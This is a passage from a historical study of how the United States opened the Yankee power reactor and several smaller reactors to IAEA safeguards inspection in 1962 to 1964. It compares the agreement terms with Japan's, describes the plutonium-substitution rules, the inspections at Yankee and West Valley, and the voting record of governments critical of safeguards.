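Fisher also returned to the arguments of 1960. He said that opening the smaller reactors had not diminished American sovereignty, and that inspection was not a heavy burden because it relied on records and controls that a prudent manager would keep anyway. He preferred international inspectors to the supplier's own because governments had little reason to doubt the objectivity of a staff drawn from many countries.

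His suggestion that nuclear powers should accept "the same inspection" they recommended to others addressed the complaint of discrimination more directly than anything in the American documents of 1960, although he did not use that word. But it covered only peaceful activities and let each power choose how many plants to open.

### Why Yankee was different

The first four reactors were all below the 100-megawatt limit of the original rules. Yankee produced 600 megawatts of heat, about 13 times as much as the Ohio reactor. The United States could hardly have offered Yankee in 1960, when it was just starting up and the Agency had no procedures for a plant of its size. The Board did not adopt them until 26 February 1964, eight days before Fisher spoke.

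Yankee was also a privately owned business, whereas Fisher described the earlier reactors as the United States' own. The week after the announcement, *TIME* reported that the $57 million plant belonged to the Yankee Atomic Electric Company, a combine of a dozen New England utilities. In 1963 it generated more than a billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, an average of roughly 115 megawatts. An inspection that interrupted generation would cost the owners money, so foreign power companies would learn more about the burden of inspection from a successful trial there than from one at a government research reactor.

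Washington was also offering access to a plant that it did not own. Neither Fisher nor *TIME* explained how the government had obtained the owners' consent. Fisher also did not explain why the government chose Yankee. Size alone does not account for the choice, since the Dresden plant near Chicago had a higher electrical output when the two were new.

Fisher promised only that the invitation would not depend on what other countries did. He did not say how long the inspections would last, but *TIME* reported that inspection at Rowe would be permanent.

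### The first Soviet response

Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, spoke later at the same meeting about military budgets and foreign troops. He did not mention Yankee in his speech, which fills about 13 pages of the record. Sir Paul Mason of the United Kingdom promised to study Fisher's proposals carefully, and Brazil's delegate expressed interest in them. India's delegate did not speak that day.

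The only Russian comment *TIME* could report by the end of the week came from Tsarapkin. "You know this is a very difficult subject," he said. "We are very sensitive about controls." According to the magazine, the main purpose of the offer had been to draw the Soviet Union into inspection, although Fisher had presented this as one of two purposes.

Washington had been warned of the Soviet position three days before the announcement. On 2 March the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a message from Khrushchev to Llewellyn Thompson of the State Department. Thompson remarked that it did not respond to Johnson's suggestion of inspecting closed plutonium plants. According to the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, Dobrynin replied that he had no further instructions, but that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament". The Yankee offer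 was inspection without disarmament, as Fisher acknowledged when he told the Committee that he was talking about peaceful reactors rather than the destruction of armaments.

The Soviet Union helped approve rules for inspecting large reactors in other countries. The Board's decision of 26 February was unanimous, and Fisher thanked the Soviet government for its co-operation. A week later, the Soviet government did not respond to an invitation to open one of its own large reactors to inspection.

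The Soviet Union was more willing to act when no inspectors were involved. On 9 March Johnson proposed that the two governments jointly announce cuts in the production of weapon material, and they did so on 20 April, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Nobody inspected these cuts, and according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history, it is doubtful that the Soviet Union kept its promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors.

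The same history concludes that setting an example with a reactor had improved the American image among non-aligned countries but that "the Soviets did not follow suit". It describes the reactor as shut down, which Yankee was not, so this is either a mistake or a reference to another case. It also concludes that raising the spread of nuclear weapons in a public forum did not improve the prospects for agreement. Doing so gave Soviet delegates a chance to attack the multilateral force, a planned NATO nuclear force under joint control, which they regarded as a way of spreading nuclear weapons.

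## What the United States accepted in the 1962 and 1964 agreements

Each offer became binding on the United States only when it signed an agreement with the Agency. The Board accepted McCone's offer on 28 February 1962, and the agreement took effect on 1 June, twenty months after his speech. The Board accepted the Yankee invitation on 11 June 1964, and the new agreement took effect on 1 August, less than five months after the invitation.

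The IAEA published both agreements under the title *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards*, in 1962 and 1964. The 1962 agreement gives the Agency's need for a "field laboratory" as a reason for the agreement. The 1964 agreement omits that phrase and mentions only American support for the Agency's expanded programme. In *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace*, Willrich called the 1964 agreement a full safeguards agreement and the 1962 agreement something closer to a training exercise. The terms mostly support his view, although the 1964 agreement was easier to leave.

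### The reactors

- **Brookhaven Graphite Research Reactor, New York (1962 and 1964):** 20 megawatts of heat, graphite core, air-cooled, 90 per cent enriched fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission owned it.
- **Brookhaven Medical Research Reactor, New York (1962 and 1964):** 3 megawatts, water-cooled, 90 per cent enriched fuel. The Commission owned it.
- **Experimental Boiling Water Reactor, Illinois (1962 only):** 40 megawatts, slightly enriched fuel with some highly enriched elements. The Commission owned it.
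- **Piqua, Ohio (1962 and 1964):** 45.5 megawatts, a power reactor with an organic liquid as coolant and moderator, slightly enriched fuel. The Commission owned it and the city of Piqua ran it.
- **Yankee, Massachusetts (1964 only):** 600 megawatts, pressurised water, slightly enriched fuel. The Yankee Atomic Electric Company owned and ran it.

Replacing the boiling water reactor with Yankee raised the total thermal power under inspection from 108.5 to 668.5 megawatts. The first agreement had covered the boiling water reactor for only one year, and Seaborg gave Congress no other reason for its absence from the second.

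An annex to the 1962 agreement specified which buildings at each site were open to inspection. At the graphite reactor, inspectors could enter the reactor building, the fan house and the fuel stores, but not the laboratory next door. At the medical reactor, they could enter the reactor's block but not the rest of the medical centre. The United States could store other nuclear material at these sites without inspection if it identified that material and kept it separate.

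### The terms side by side

The table also includes the September 1963 agreement under which the Agency took over Washington's checks on American supplies to Japan. Its text is in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963). All three agreements used the 1961 safeguards rules and the rules for inspectors in the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961).

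| Term | United States, 1962 | United States, 1964 | Japan, 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspection covers | Four named reactors, the material in them and the material they make | The same, with Yankee replacing the boiling water reactor | Reactors, equipment and material from the United States, and the material made with them |
| Routine reports | 2 to 12 a year for each reactor | Normally 2 a year, up to 12 for large reactors | Normally 2 a year |
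| Routine visits | At most 2 a year at the medical reactor and Piqua, 4 at the boiling water reactor; no limit at the graphite reactor | Limits from the Agency's table; access at all times to two reactors | Limits from the Agency's table |
| Notice of routine visits | One week | None where access is continuous, otherwise one week | One week |
| Sending material to an uninspected plant at home | Allowed, with replacement before the transfer | Allowed, with replacement of the same type at an agreed time | No provision |
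| Plutonium that can leave without replacement | 1,000 grams | 1,000 grams | 1,000 grams, only to plants abroad |
| Findings | Confidential unless the United States consents | Summaries may be published; details may go to the Board | Confidential unless the state concerned consents |
| Expenses | Each side pays its own; the Agency pays for equipment, lodging and transport it requests | The Agency pays for its inspectors and for what it requests in writing | The Agency pays for its inspectors and for what it requests |
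| Disputes | Binding arbitration | Binding arbitration | Binding arbitration |
| Breaches | No separate clause | Demand for correction, reports, suspension of safeguards, penalties under the Statute | The same, with the return of supplies and loss of membership rights spelled out |
| Length | Two years; one for the boiling water reactor | Five years | Four years |
| Early exit | No provision | Six months' notice | Six months' notice |

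### The pledge and the research exception

The United States promised not to use the reactors, or the plutonium and other special fissionable material they produced, "in such a way as to further any military purpose". This ruled out not only making bombs but also, for example, secret work on submarine reactors. The 1964 agreement extended the promise to fuel while it was in a reactor and to any material that replaced the reactors' own plutonium. In both agreements, the promise lasted only while the agreement was in force and did not apply to any other American plant.

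Both agreements counted research as peaceful, whoever sponsored it, if it was in a recognised area of basic research. They also counted research with a specific peaceful application if the results would be published or given to the Agency on request. The armed services could therefore have paid for such research at Brookhaven without breaking the pledge. From 1964 inspectors could check this work by visiting the reactor, seeing the people who did the research and reading the documents kept there.

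Japan's agreement with the Agency had no research exception. In the underlying supply agreement with the United States, the *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958, "The World and Japan" Database), Japan guaranteed that it would not use American supplies for atomic weapons, for research on them or for any other military purpose.

### Reports and visits

The 20-megawatt graphite reactor at Brookhaven was the American reactor most open to inspection in 1962. The United States sent a report on it every month and set no limit on visits, although the IAEA's published examples gave five visits a year for a research reactor of the same size and enrichment. The difference was probably due to the amount of fuel on site. The table of visits was based on either a year's throughput of fuel or the stock on hand, whichever was larger, so a reactor with a large stock could exceed the table's range.

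In 1962, inspectors could visit the graphite reactor "at any time", but the rules for inspectors required a week's notice. The notice had to give the inspectors' names, their times of arrival and departure, and what they meant to inspect. For a special inspection after an incident, the notice could be as short as 24 hours.

The 1964 agreement removed the notice requirement for any plant that inspectors could enter at any time. *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* counts two such reactors, which must be Yankee and the graphite reactor. The Agency could station inspectors in the United States to watch these plants continuously, or make any number of surprise visits, as it soon did at Yankee. The United States accepted surprise visits more than a year before they entered the general rules in September 1965.

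All three agreements gave the host government the same protections. It had 30 days to accept or refuse a proposed inspector. If it refused, the Director General would suggest someone else, and if it kept refusing, he could take the matter to the Board. The Agency told the government the results of each visit, and the government could send its own report to the Board if it disagreed.

The United States accepted a stricter rule than Japan for disputes over how much plutonium a reactor had made. The Agency's figure stood until it and the United States settled the dispute. In Japan's case, the Agency could check the calculation, but the parties had to agree on any correction.

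### Secrecy, costs and breaches

Under the 1962 agreement, the Agency needed American consent to share anything it learned with any state, organisation or person outside its staff. Read literally, this applied even to the Board, whose members represent governments. The 1964 agreement allowed the Agency to give the Board the details it needed and to publish summary information about the plants and material under safeguards. Japan's agreement used the stricter 1962 wording.

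Secrecy made the American reactors less useful as a demonstration. A foreign power company could learn that Yankee was under inspection, but the Agency could not publish details of what its inspectors had seen there without Washington's consent. Other governments had wanted the same secrecy. Charles Thomas of the State Department told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that many member states had feared the Agency's checks would be used as cover for commercial espionage.

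The United States spent little on inspection beyond its own staff time. In the 1962 agreement, the Agency also agreed to compensate the United States for any injury or damage its inspectors caused. The 1964 agreement has no such clause.

If a dispute under either American agreement went to arbitration, each side named one arbitrator and those two chose a third. If one side failed to name its arbitrator within thirty days, the other could ask the President of the International Court of Justice to name one. The tribunal decided by majority, and its decisions bound both sides. Under the 1962 agreement, the Board could order any of its decisions applying the agreement to take effect at once, while arbitration continued. Under the 1964 agreement, this power covered decisions about breaches and about the Agency's inability to apply safeguards.

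The 1964 agreement also followed the Statute's steps for responding to a breach and added one. If the United States did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board could suspend the Agency's duty to apply safeguards for as long as the Agency could not apply them effectively.

The wording for Japan was similar, but as a recipient state Japan had more to lose from the penalties. The Board could have embarrassed the United States by announcing that it could no longer vouch for Yankee, and might have suspended American membership rights, but it could not have shut the reactor down.

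### Replacing Yankee's plutonium

Safeguards followed the plutonium that Yankee made even after the used fuel left the plant. That created a difficulty if the fuel went to an American reprocessing plant that was closed to inspectors. The 1964 agreement dealt with it through substitution. With about 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, it would have worked as follows:

1. The United States reports the plutonium in Yankee's used fuel, and the Agency checks the calculation.
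2. The fuel goes to the uninspected plant, solely for processing, reprocessing or testing. The Agency suspends safeguards on the 100 kilograms in it.
3. At an agreed time, the United States places another 100 kilograms of plutonium, not already under safeguards, where inspectors can reach it. It may subtract processing losses, so if the plant loses 1 per cent, 99 kilograms are enough.
4. If the original plutonium later returns to safeguards, the replacement is released.

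The United States could keep up to 1,000 grams of plutonium outside safeguards without replacing it. That is 1 per cent of Yankee's annual output, or less than four days' production. The limit applied to the total outstanding at any moment, so the United States could not remove another kilogram each year. Yankee would make about 500 kilograms over the agreement's five years. If all of it went to uninspected plants, the United States would have to place at least 499 kilograms of other plutonium under safeguards, before any allowance for losses.

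The 1962 agreement required the United States to provide replacement material before removing the original. The 1964 agreement required replacement "at a time to be agreed", which allowed a delay between removal and replacement. It was stricter about what could serve as a replacement, requiring the same type of material rather than just an equal amount of "nuclear material". But it did not mention purity, so the United States could have replaced nearly pure plutonium-239 with plutonium containing more of the heavier isotopes. The Agency's revised rules of 1965 required similar quality, but rule changes applied to the American reactors only if both sides agreed.

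After an exchange, inspectors could count and measure the replacement material. They had no right to enter the reprocessing plant or to find out where Yankee's own plutonium had gone, and the United States did not have to bring that plutonium back. The agreement also left some doubt about whether the pledge of peaceful use still covered it. The pledge applied to material the reactors had made "or materials substituted therefor", which could mean both the original material and its replacement, or only the replacement.

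For a country with a large military stock, this was less of a loophole than it sounds. If the government used 100 kilograms of Yankee's plutonium for weapons, it had to give up 100 kilograms of equally good plutonium from elsewhere, so the total available for weapons stayed the same. That total matters more than where the plutonium came from.

However, inspectors did lose a check on the amount of plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that controls have to apply at every step fuel passes through, because each step provides a check on the figures from the one before. A reactor's power record gives only a rough estimate of the plutonium in its fuel, and analysis at the reprocessing plant gives a much better one. Without access to that plant, the Agency would have had to rely on the rough estimate and accept the plant's own figure for its processing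 losses. If the estimate were off by 4 per cent, the error implied by the Agency's own table of visits, a year's plutonium would be uncertain by 4 kilograms, four times the amount that could leave without replacement.

Yankee's uranium was easier to release from safeguards. They covered it only while it was in the reactor facility or mixed with safeguarded material, so once a reprocessing plant had separated it from the plutonium, it could leave safeguards without being replaced. Japan, however, had to keep uranium recovered from American fuel under safeguards.

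In practice, the United States did not always need substitution. By 1967, according to the IAEA, Yankee's used fuel was going to a reprocessing plant that was also under inspection.

### What Japan could not do

Japan could not make such an exchange at home. The general rules of 1961 allowed a state to send safeguarded material to one of its own uninspected plants if it provided a replacement, but Japan's agreement allowed this only for plants in other countries, including uninspected ones in the United States. Under the 1958 supply agreement, the Atomic Energy Commission also decided where Japan's American fuel went for reprocessing.

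Even when both countries needed the Agency's approval, the United States was in a better position than Japan, because the Agency had promised in advance to approve any transfer within the United States that required it and had made no such promise to Japan about Japanese transfers.

The two countries also differed in what came under inspection. The United States chose four reactors, and the Agency could not add a fifth without American consent. Japan's list of inspected items grew as it imported American nuclear supplies. The two governments had to notify the Agency of most shipments within two weeks of arrival, and Japan had to report the plutonium it made with those supplies. Japanese equipment also counted as listed while it used or processed listed material. Still, the agreement covered only what came from the United States, so it did not oblige Japan to open a reactor it had built and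 fuelled on its own.

The Japanese agreement also placed one duty on the United States, which was to use any plutonium it bought from Japan only for peaceful purposes. The United States had an option to buy plutonium that Japan did not need, and Japanese critics of the 1958 agreement complained that nothing in it stopped the United States from using this plutonium in weapons. According to *International Activities*, an Atomic Energy Commission report, the United States already had a policy of peaceful use and prepared an amendment to say so. The 1963 agreement repeated the promise and made the Agency responsible for checking it. But the United States could again use substitution, and inspectors would then see only the replacement.

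### The freedom to leave

The 1964 agreement, which covered the Yankee reactor at Rowe, ran for five years, and either side could end it sooner on six months' notice. The 1962 agreement had no such exit clause, so the United States had committed its small reactors for the full term. *TIME* reported that inspection at Rowe was permanent, but the 1964 terms did not require that.

Japan also had the right to end its 1963 agreement on six months' notice, but American inspectors could then have returned, because the United States had only suspended its own inspection rights while the Agency carried out inspections. Japan would also have remained bound by its guarantee of peaceful use.

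To escape both sets of inspectors, Japan would have had to end the supply agreement. The agreement, as reproduced in the "The World and Japan" Database, let either country end it during its ten-year term if talks on bringing in the Agency failed. Japan would then have had to return all the uranium and other nuclear material it had received and still held. If Japan broke the safeguards terms and did not fix the breach, the United States could end the agreement and demand the equipment back too. The agreement allowed Japan to obtain up to 2,700 kilograms of uranium-235 for its reactors, so Japan might have had to shut down power stations if it gave up this supply.

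The United States faced no comparable loss. If it had given notice after two and a half years, the agreement would have ended after three, by which time Yankee would have made about 300 kilograms of plutonium. Safeguards on that plutonium, or on any material that had replaced it, would have ended the same day, along with the promise not to use it for military purposes. *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* identifies a 1965 agreement between Denmark, the United Kingdom and the Agency as the first to keep safeguards on plutonium after the agreement had ended.

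The United States did not let its customers' obligations lapse so easily. Brazil's supply agreement was due to expire in August 1965, before a new one could take effect, so the Brazilian government confirmed in writing that it would keep to the old terms until the new one began. The notes are in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hearings. Israel gave a similar assurance that year. Seaborg also explained in the hearings that the United States had previously renewed some agreements for only short periods because it was trying to persuade those countries to accept the Agency's inspectors. Once Israel agreed, the United States offered it a ten-year renewal.

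The American reactors may have had a similar gap, with no such assurance. The 1962 agreement expired at the start of June 1964 for the two Brookhaven reactors and Piqua, and the 1964 agreement took effect on 1 August. Unless the two sides extended the first agreement, which it allowed them to do, no safeguards applied to these reactors for two months.

Neither country used its right to leave early. A protocol extended Japan's agreement in November 1967 ("The World and Japan" Database, *Protocol Extending the Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1967). An exchange of letters extended the American agreement of 1964 (University of Oregon, *Agreement Extending The Agreement Of June 15, 1964*), years before the much wider agreement of 1977 entered into force.

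## What the inspections showed and whether critics were persuaded

The Agency's inspectors made 23 visits to American reactors between June 1962 and May 1965. John Hall of the Atomic Energy Commission gave the count for each reactor in a letter printed with the hearings of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The times in the table leave out June and July 1964, which fell between the two agreements.

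| Reactor | Visits by May 1965 | Time under inspection | Limit on routine visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental Boiling Water Reactor | 3 | 12 months | 4 a year |
| Brookhaven Medical | 5 | About 33 months | 2 a year under the 1962 agreement |
| Brookhaven Graphite | 7 | About 33 months | None |
| Piqua | 5 | About 33 months | 2 a year under the 1962 agreement |
| Yankee | 3 | About 9 months | None |

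The Agency could visit the graphite reactor as often as it liked, but its inspectors went about once every five months, only slightly more often than they went to the medical reactor or Piqua. They seem to have covered several sites in one trip. The IAEA's *Annual Report of the Board of Governors to the General Conference* (1964) records visits to the graphite reactor and Piqua in November 1963, and to those two and the medical reactor in May 1964.

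Inspectors visited Yankee three times in nine months, a rate of four visits a year, whereas the Agency's table implied about twenty for a plant of that size. Yankee formed about 25 kilograms of plutonium every three months. With the 4 per cent measuring error implied by the table, the plutonium account could be wrong by 1 kilogram between visits, five times the Agency's standard of 0.2 kilograms. The shortfall in visits mattered less than these figures suggest, because operators of a pressurised-water reactor like Yankee have to shut it down and open its vessel before they can remove fuel, which a power company could hardly do in secret.

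### The surprise visits to Yankee

Two of the three Yankee inspections came without notice to the government or the plant's managers. In the latest, a single inspector from Argentina "just showed up one morning", according to Henry Smyth, the American representative to the Agency. The plant promptly told the Atomic Energy Commission, which could have sent someone to join the inspector but did not. When a congressman asked about escorts, neither Smyth nor Myron Kratzer, the Commission's director of international affairs, could say what had happened after the inspector arrived.

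On other visits, the Commission's own safeguards staff usually went along. Kratzer said they went to see how the Agency worked and pick up ideas, not for lack of trust, since the United States regarded the inspections as a demonstration.

The inspector's Argentine nationality made the demonstration more valuable, because it meant that a citizen of a recipient state had walked unannounced into a privately owned American power station. Argentina had agreed in December 1964 to let the Agency take over American checks on its nuclear supplies, as its delegate recalled in the IAEA's *Official Record of the Ninety-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1965). Smyth listed eleven inspectors from eleven countries, including Burma, Hungary, Pakistan, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, but Charles Thomas of the State Department put the authorised number at nine.

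Smyth knew of no problems with access in any country the Agency had visited, but he did not think the system had yet faced its real test. That would come over the next four or five years, when power stations with significant amounts of material came under inspection, beginning with Yankee.

### Following Yankee's fuel to West Valley

In the summer of 1967 inspectors followed Yankee's used fuel to a reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, owned by a private company, Nuclear Fuel Services. The plant had cost $32 million and opened in April 1966. According to the IAEA's *More Experience in Safeguards*, the Agency had never before inspected a plant that extracted plutonium.

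Inspectors stayed from 27 July to 23 September, and processing of the safeguarded fuel began on 8 August, according to *I.A.E.A. Safeguards Inspection at Nuclear Fuel Services, West Valley, N.Y.* by Sharpe (1968), an Agency official. The IAEA counted eleven members of its staff, of nine nationalities, while *International Inspections in the U.S.* by Downing (1968), of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a ten-man team. Neither account explains the difference. By either count, the team was about as large as the Agency's entire inspectorate had been two years earlier.

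The work was unlike a reactor inspection. Workers at West Valley dissolved the fuel by remote control behind concrete walls five feet thick, so there were soon no fuel elements left to count. The inspectors had to measure and sample the material instead, and strike a balance:

unaccounted plutonium = plutonium in the fuel − plutonium recovered − plutonium in the waste

According to Sharpe, the Agency wanted its own verified figures for all three quantities on the right. It also wanted to watch the plant, to confirm that all the used fuel went into the process and that plutonium left only through the official outlets. It needed both checks because the balance would still come out right if someone removed fuel before it was measured. A little plutonium drawn off during processing could also pass for measurement error, since an error of only 1 per cent in 100 kilograms is a kilogram.

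The American agreement covered all the plutonium in Yankee's fuel but only partly covered the uranium, which made this a slightly odd rehearsal. Sharpe called this an anomaly and thought such a restriction would be unnatural in a wider safeguards system.

The IAEA wrote that the inspection ensured the 100 kilograms of plutonium recovered from Yankee's fuel each year would serve only peaceful purposes. This claim was too strong, because inspectors could detect a diversion but not prevent one, and the American promise of peaceful use would end when the agreement did.

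### What the Agency learned

The Agency needed practice at inspecting reactors, and for two years it had few other places to get it. Until 1964 every other reactor under its safeguards was of very low power, according to its annual report, and it did not carry out its first inspection in Japan until May of that year. The IAEA later said the Yankee visits had helped considerably in developing its methods for large reactors, but it did not describe those methods.

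Smyth told Congress that the early inspections had uncovered problems that would have been very hard to foresee. He also said the Agency had found that it needed different kinds of staff, such as accountants, because so much of the work consisted of following material through reports.

Meanwhile, the Agency was paying for research on three weaknesses in its methods. According to the IAEA annual report, the Agency wanted a way to determine a reactor's power without relying on the operator, a "fingerprint" for each fuel element so that nobody could use the fuel secretly, and a quick test of whether used fuel contained as much fissile material as the reactor's output implied. Inspectors at Brookhaven and Piqua would have met all three problems, but the report does not attribute the research to those visits.

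On this evidence, the "field laboratory" worked as intended. It gave a small staff its first experience of medium-sized reactors, then a large power station, then a reprocessing plant, each before the Agency had to inspect many such plants elsewhere.

### The votes of 1963 to 1965

The United States also wanted other governments to accept inspection, which Downing gives as the reason for submitting the first four reactors. Opposition fell sharply once inspections began. The 1963 votes in the table come from the IAEA's *Extension of the Agency's Safeguard System* (1963) and *Official Record of the Eightieth Plenary Meeting* (1964), and the Board's votes come from the Joint Committee hearings.

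| Date | Decision | Result | American reactors under inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1960 | General Conference takes note of the first rules | 43 for, 19 against, 2 abstaining | None (four offered) |
| September 1963 | Committee backs the extension to large reactors | 51 for, 3 against, 3 abstaining | Three small ones |
| September 1963 | General Conference takes note of the extension | 57 for, 4 against, 6 abstaining | Three small ones |
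| February 1964 | Board puts the extension into effect | No votes against | Three small ones |
| February 1965 | Board provisionally approves the revised rules | Unanimous | Three small ones and Yankee |

It is fair to compare the two Conference votes because each resolution took note of rules the Board had provisionally approved and asked the Board to consider delegates' views before putting the rules into effect.

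The Yankee offer came too late to influence the votes on large reactors. The Conference voted five months before Fisher announced the offer, and the Board voted eight days before. By the Board's vote, governments had heard Johnson's general promise of January 1964, but the only American reactors they could cite as examples were the three small ones. Yankee could have influenced only the vote of February 1965, when it had been under inspection for six months.

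Much of the shift came from a change in the Soviet position. The Soviet bloc had cast eight of the nineteen votes against the first rules. Three years later Poland's delegate, Billig, who had criticised those rules, said that everyone agreed on safeguards for reactors above 100 megawatts, although inspectors should go only where they were really necessary. His speech, in the IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1963), also suggests why his government might have changed its mind. He welcomed the treaty to limit nuclear tests that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had just concluded in Moscow, and he accused West Germany of trying to acquire nuclear weapons whatever the consequences. A government that feared this had good reason to want checks on other countries' reactors, whether or not the United States opened any of its own.

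The Soviet bloc accounts for only part of the change. Eleven countries outside it had voted against the rules in 1960. The record of the 1963 vote gives only totals, but since just four delegations voted against the extension, at least seven of those eleven must have supported it, abstained or missed the vote. Some may have followed the Soviet Union, and the American inspections may have reassured others.

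The records better support another explanation, that the sponsors made concessions. India's main objection in 1963 was to safeguards on equipment. Four of the eight experts the Board had consulted also wanted to re-examine the principle of safeguarding equipment. Bhabha thought it irrational to extend a system whose basis was about to be reviewed, and he said India could not accept the extension as it stood. The seventeen sponsors, including the United States, then revised their draft so that the Board would consider India's amendments, and India agreed that the committee need not discuss them further. The resolution also noted that the coming review would pay particular attention to equipment.

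The 1965 revision went further in the same direction. Thomas told Congress that the first rules had caused vigorous political conflict, and that the unanimous vote for the new ones did not mean everyone had agreed. Smyth had been struck by how reasonable the debate was in a working group of 23 countries. Yugoslavia, which had voted against the rules in 1960, told the 1965 Conference that the revised system would be more effective and would lighten the burden on countries receiving assistance, though it still wanted simpler procedures and lower costs. Its delegate did not mention any inspection in the United States when explaining why the rules had become more acceptable.

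### Who mentioned the American reactors

At the General Conference in September 1962, Seaborg had said that the United States had volunteered the reactors to demonstrate that the system was acceptable, and that the first inspections had taken place (*Official Record of the Sixty-Sixth Plenary Meeting*, 1962). Neither Yugoslavia's delegate, who spoke earlier in the meeting, nor Pakistan's, who spoke right after him, mentioned the offer.

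Bhabha, Billig and Indonesia's delegate all discussed safeguards in September 1963, more than a year after the inspections began, and none of them cited the American reactors. Indonesia said that it opposed safeguards in principle and that developing nations were unlikely to spend their limited resources on weapons.

Critics' silence is weak evidence that the inspections failed to persuade them, since diplomats seldom admit that a rival has influenced them. Supporters of safeguards had no such reason to keep quiet, but in the IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1964), which covers the same debate of September 1963, Iran and Britain did not mention Brookhaven or Piqua either. Both instead welcomed the agreement that transferred American checks in Japan to the Agency, and Iran called that agreement particularly important.

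### The twelve transfers

By April 1965, twelve countries had signed agreements for the Agency to take over American checks: Japan, Norway, Greece, Austria, the Philippines, South Vietnam, Argentina, Portugal, Thailand, Iran, the Republic of China (Taiwan) and South Africa. There had been one such agreement in September 1963, and American officials presented the growth as a sign of confidence in the Agency.

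The case of the twelve countries is little evidence of whether critics were persuaded, because none of them had voted against the rules in 1960. Before any inspector had entered an American reactor, five of them (Japan, Norway, Portugal, Thailand and South Vietnam) had told the 1960 Conference, at Washington's request, that they favoured talks on a transfer.

The United States also had more direct means of persuasion than its own example. It renewed supply agreements only for short periods until a country agreed to a transfer. When Congressman Melvin Price asked about suggestions in the Israeli press that Israel had been pressured to accept the Agency's inspectors, Thomas replied that pressure was a difficult word to define, but that American negotiators had made "a very firm case".

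Seaborg gave a longer list of twenty countries that had accepted Agency inspection of American supplies, including some that had yet to sign a transfer agreement. Two of them, India and Yugoslavia, had voted against the rules in 1960 but accepted inspection as a condition of supply. Yugoslavia had received American material through an Agency project, and India was to receive enriched uranium for the life of a power station that an American firm was building at Tarapur, near Bombay. Bhabha saw no contradiction in this, since India had always accepted safeguards on enriched uranium and plutonium. Inspection of the American reactors may have made such terms easier for governments to defend at home, but none is on record as saying so.

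### Congressman Bates and the British offer

A better test of the American example is whether other countries copied it. At the hearing of 29 April 1965, William Bates, a congressman from Massachusetts, asked which other countries had volunteered their reactors. "Up to this time none," Kratzer replied, and he confirmed that the United States had asked others to do so. Bates asked whether they had refused. Kratzer said that talks had taken place with several countries and that he expected positive results from some but not all of them. Bates said that he would like "a little quid pro quo" and wanted to see other countries open their plants if the United States was going to open its own.

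In 1962 Abdus Salam, the physicist who spoke for Pakistan, had made a similar appeal to a different group of countries. He calculated that by 1965 countries without nuclear weapons would be running fourteen reactors of more than 25 megawatts, all usable for making weapons. He asked these countries to voluntarily let resident teams of scientists observe the reactors. Kratzer's answer shows that none of them had done so without a supplier's involvement.

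On 16 June 1965, seven weeks after the hearing, the Foreign Office minister Lord Chalfont told the House of Lords that Britain would negotiate to place the Bradwell power station in Essex under Agency safeguards (Hansard, 1965). Bradwell would be the largest installation in the world to come under the system. Its owner, the nationalised Central Electricity Generating Board, had agreed.

The text of the agreement is in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agreements for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1966). It took effect on 1 September 1966, nearly fifteen months after the announcement, and followed the American model closely:

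- **Size:** Bradwell's two reactors produced about 1,100 megawatts of heat, against Yankee's 600.
- **Length:** The agreement ran for five years, and either side could end it on six months' notice, as with Yankee.
- **Access:** Britain expressly recognised the Agency's right to station inspectors in the country. It promised visas valid for at least a year with unlimited entries, so that inspectors did not have to apply before each trip.
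- **Used fuel:** Britain could not move safeguarded material to a plant outside the agreement until it had made arrangements with the Agency, whereas the Agency had approved transfers within the United States in advance.

The timing is consistent with American influence, since the British delegate in Geneva had promised in March 1964 to study Fisher's proposals. Kratzer may have had Britain in mind when he predicted positive results. But Chalfont did not mention Yankee, and attributed the decision to Britain's general policy of helping to develop the Agency's system. Britain's offer shows that the American example could influence an ally that also had nuclear weapons, but not that it persuaded a critic, because Britain had supported the system since 1960.

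Chalfont hoped that Bradwell would in turn encourage other countries. In March 1967 another minister, William Rodgers, was still expressing that hope (Hansard, 1967).

### The complaints that remained

The critics had made five complaints, and the American inspections affected each of them differently.

The complaint that inspection fell only on countries that needed outside supply had lost some of its force, since the United States had built and fuelled all five reactors itself. Bhabha did not think this changed the system. In 1963 he told the Conference that safeguards were most effective against the countries least capable of dangerous activities, and left self-reliant countries "completely free". His account was out of date for practice in the United States, where inspectors were visiting three reactors, but it still described the rules correctly. The United States had chosen to admit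 inspectors and could later choose not to, and no other self-reliant country had followed it.

The visits offered some reassurance about sovereignty, since Smyth could point to several years of inspections without an incident. However, governments that worried about sovereignty often worried about who the inspectors would be. According to Price, Israel feared that hostile Agency officials might embarrass it by nominating one unacceptable inspector after another. The American example could not settle this fear, because the United States had no comparable enemies on the Agency's staff, apart perhaps from one Soviet and one Hungarian inspector. The Agency dealt with the problem by consulting governments informally, and the revised rules made such consultation explicit.

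A country that opposed safeguards in principle could still cooperate with an inspection. An American inspector visited Indonesia's small research reactor in January 1965, little more than a year after the Indonesian delegate had rejected safeguards at the Conference. Kratzer reported that the Indonesians had received the inspector well and that all the material was there.

The inspections did little to address the complaint that safeguards slowed the development of poorer countries. Those countries cared about equipment and, increasingly, about who would pay for safeguards. Argentina, by then a firm supporter of the system, told the 1965 Conference that the Agency should bear the cost and that members should settle the matter before signing many more agreements. The United States could handle its share of the work at five reactors, so its experience did not show how much of a burden inspections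 would be for a country with few engineers.

The inspections were most relevant to the fear of commercial espionage. Yankee and West Valley were private businesses, and the Agency sent inspectors to both on demanding terms. Their owners would have had good reason to complain if they had lost secrets or had to stop production, and American officials reported no such complaints. But Agency secrecy kept other companies from learning the details, and the owners had few rivals in the inspectors' home countries. The fear persisted and helped bring the treaty negotiations to an impasse in 1967.

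### The objection from separate weapons plants

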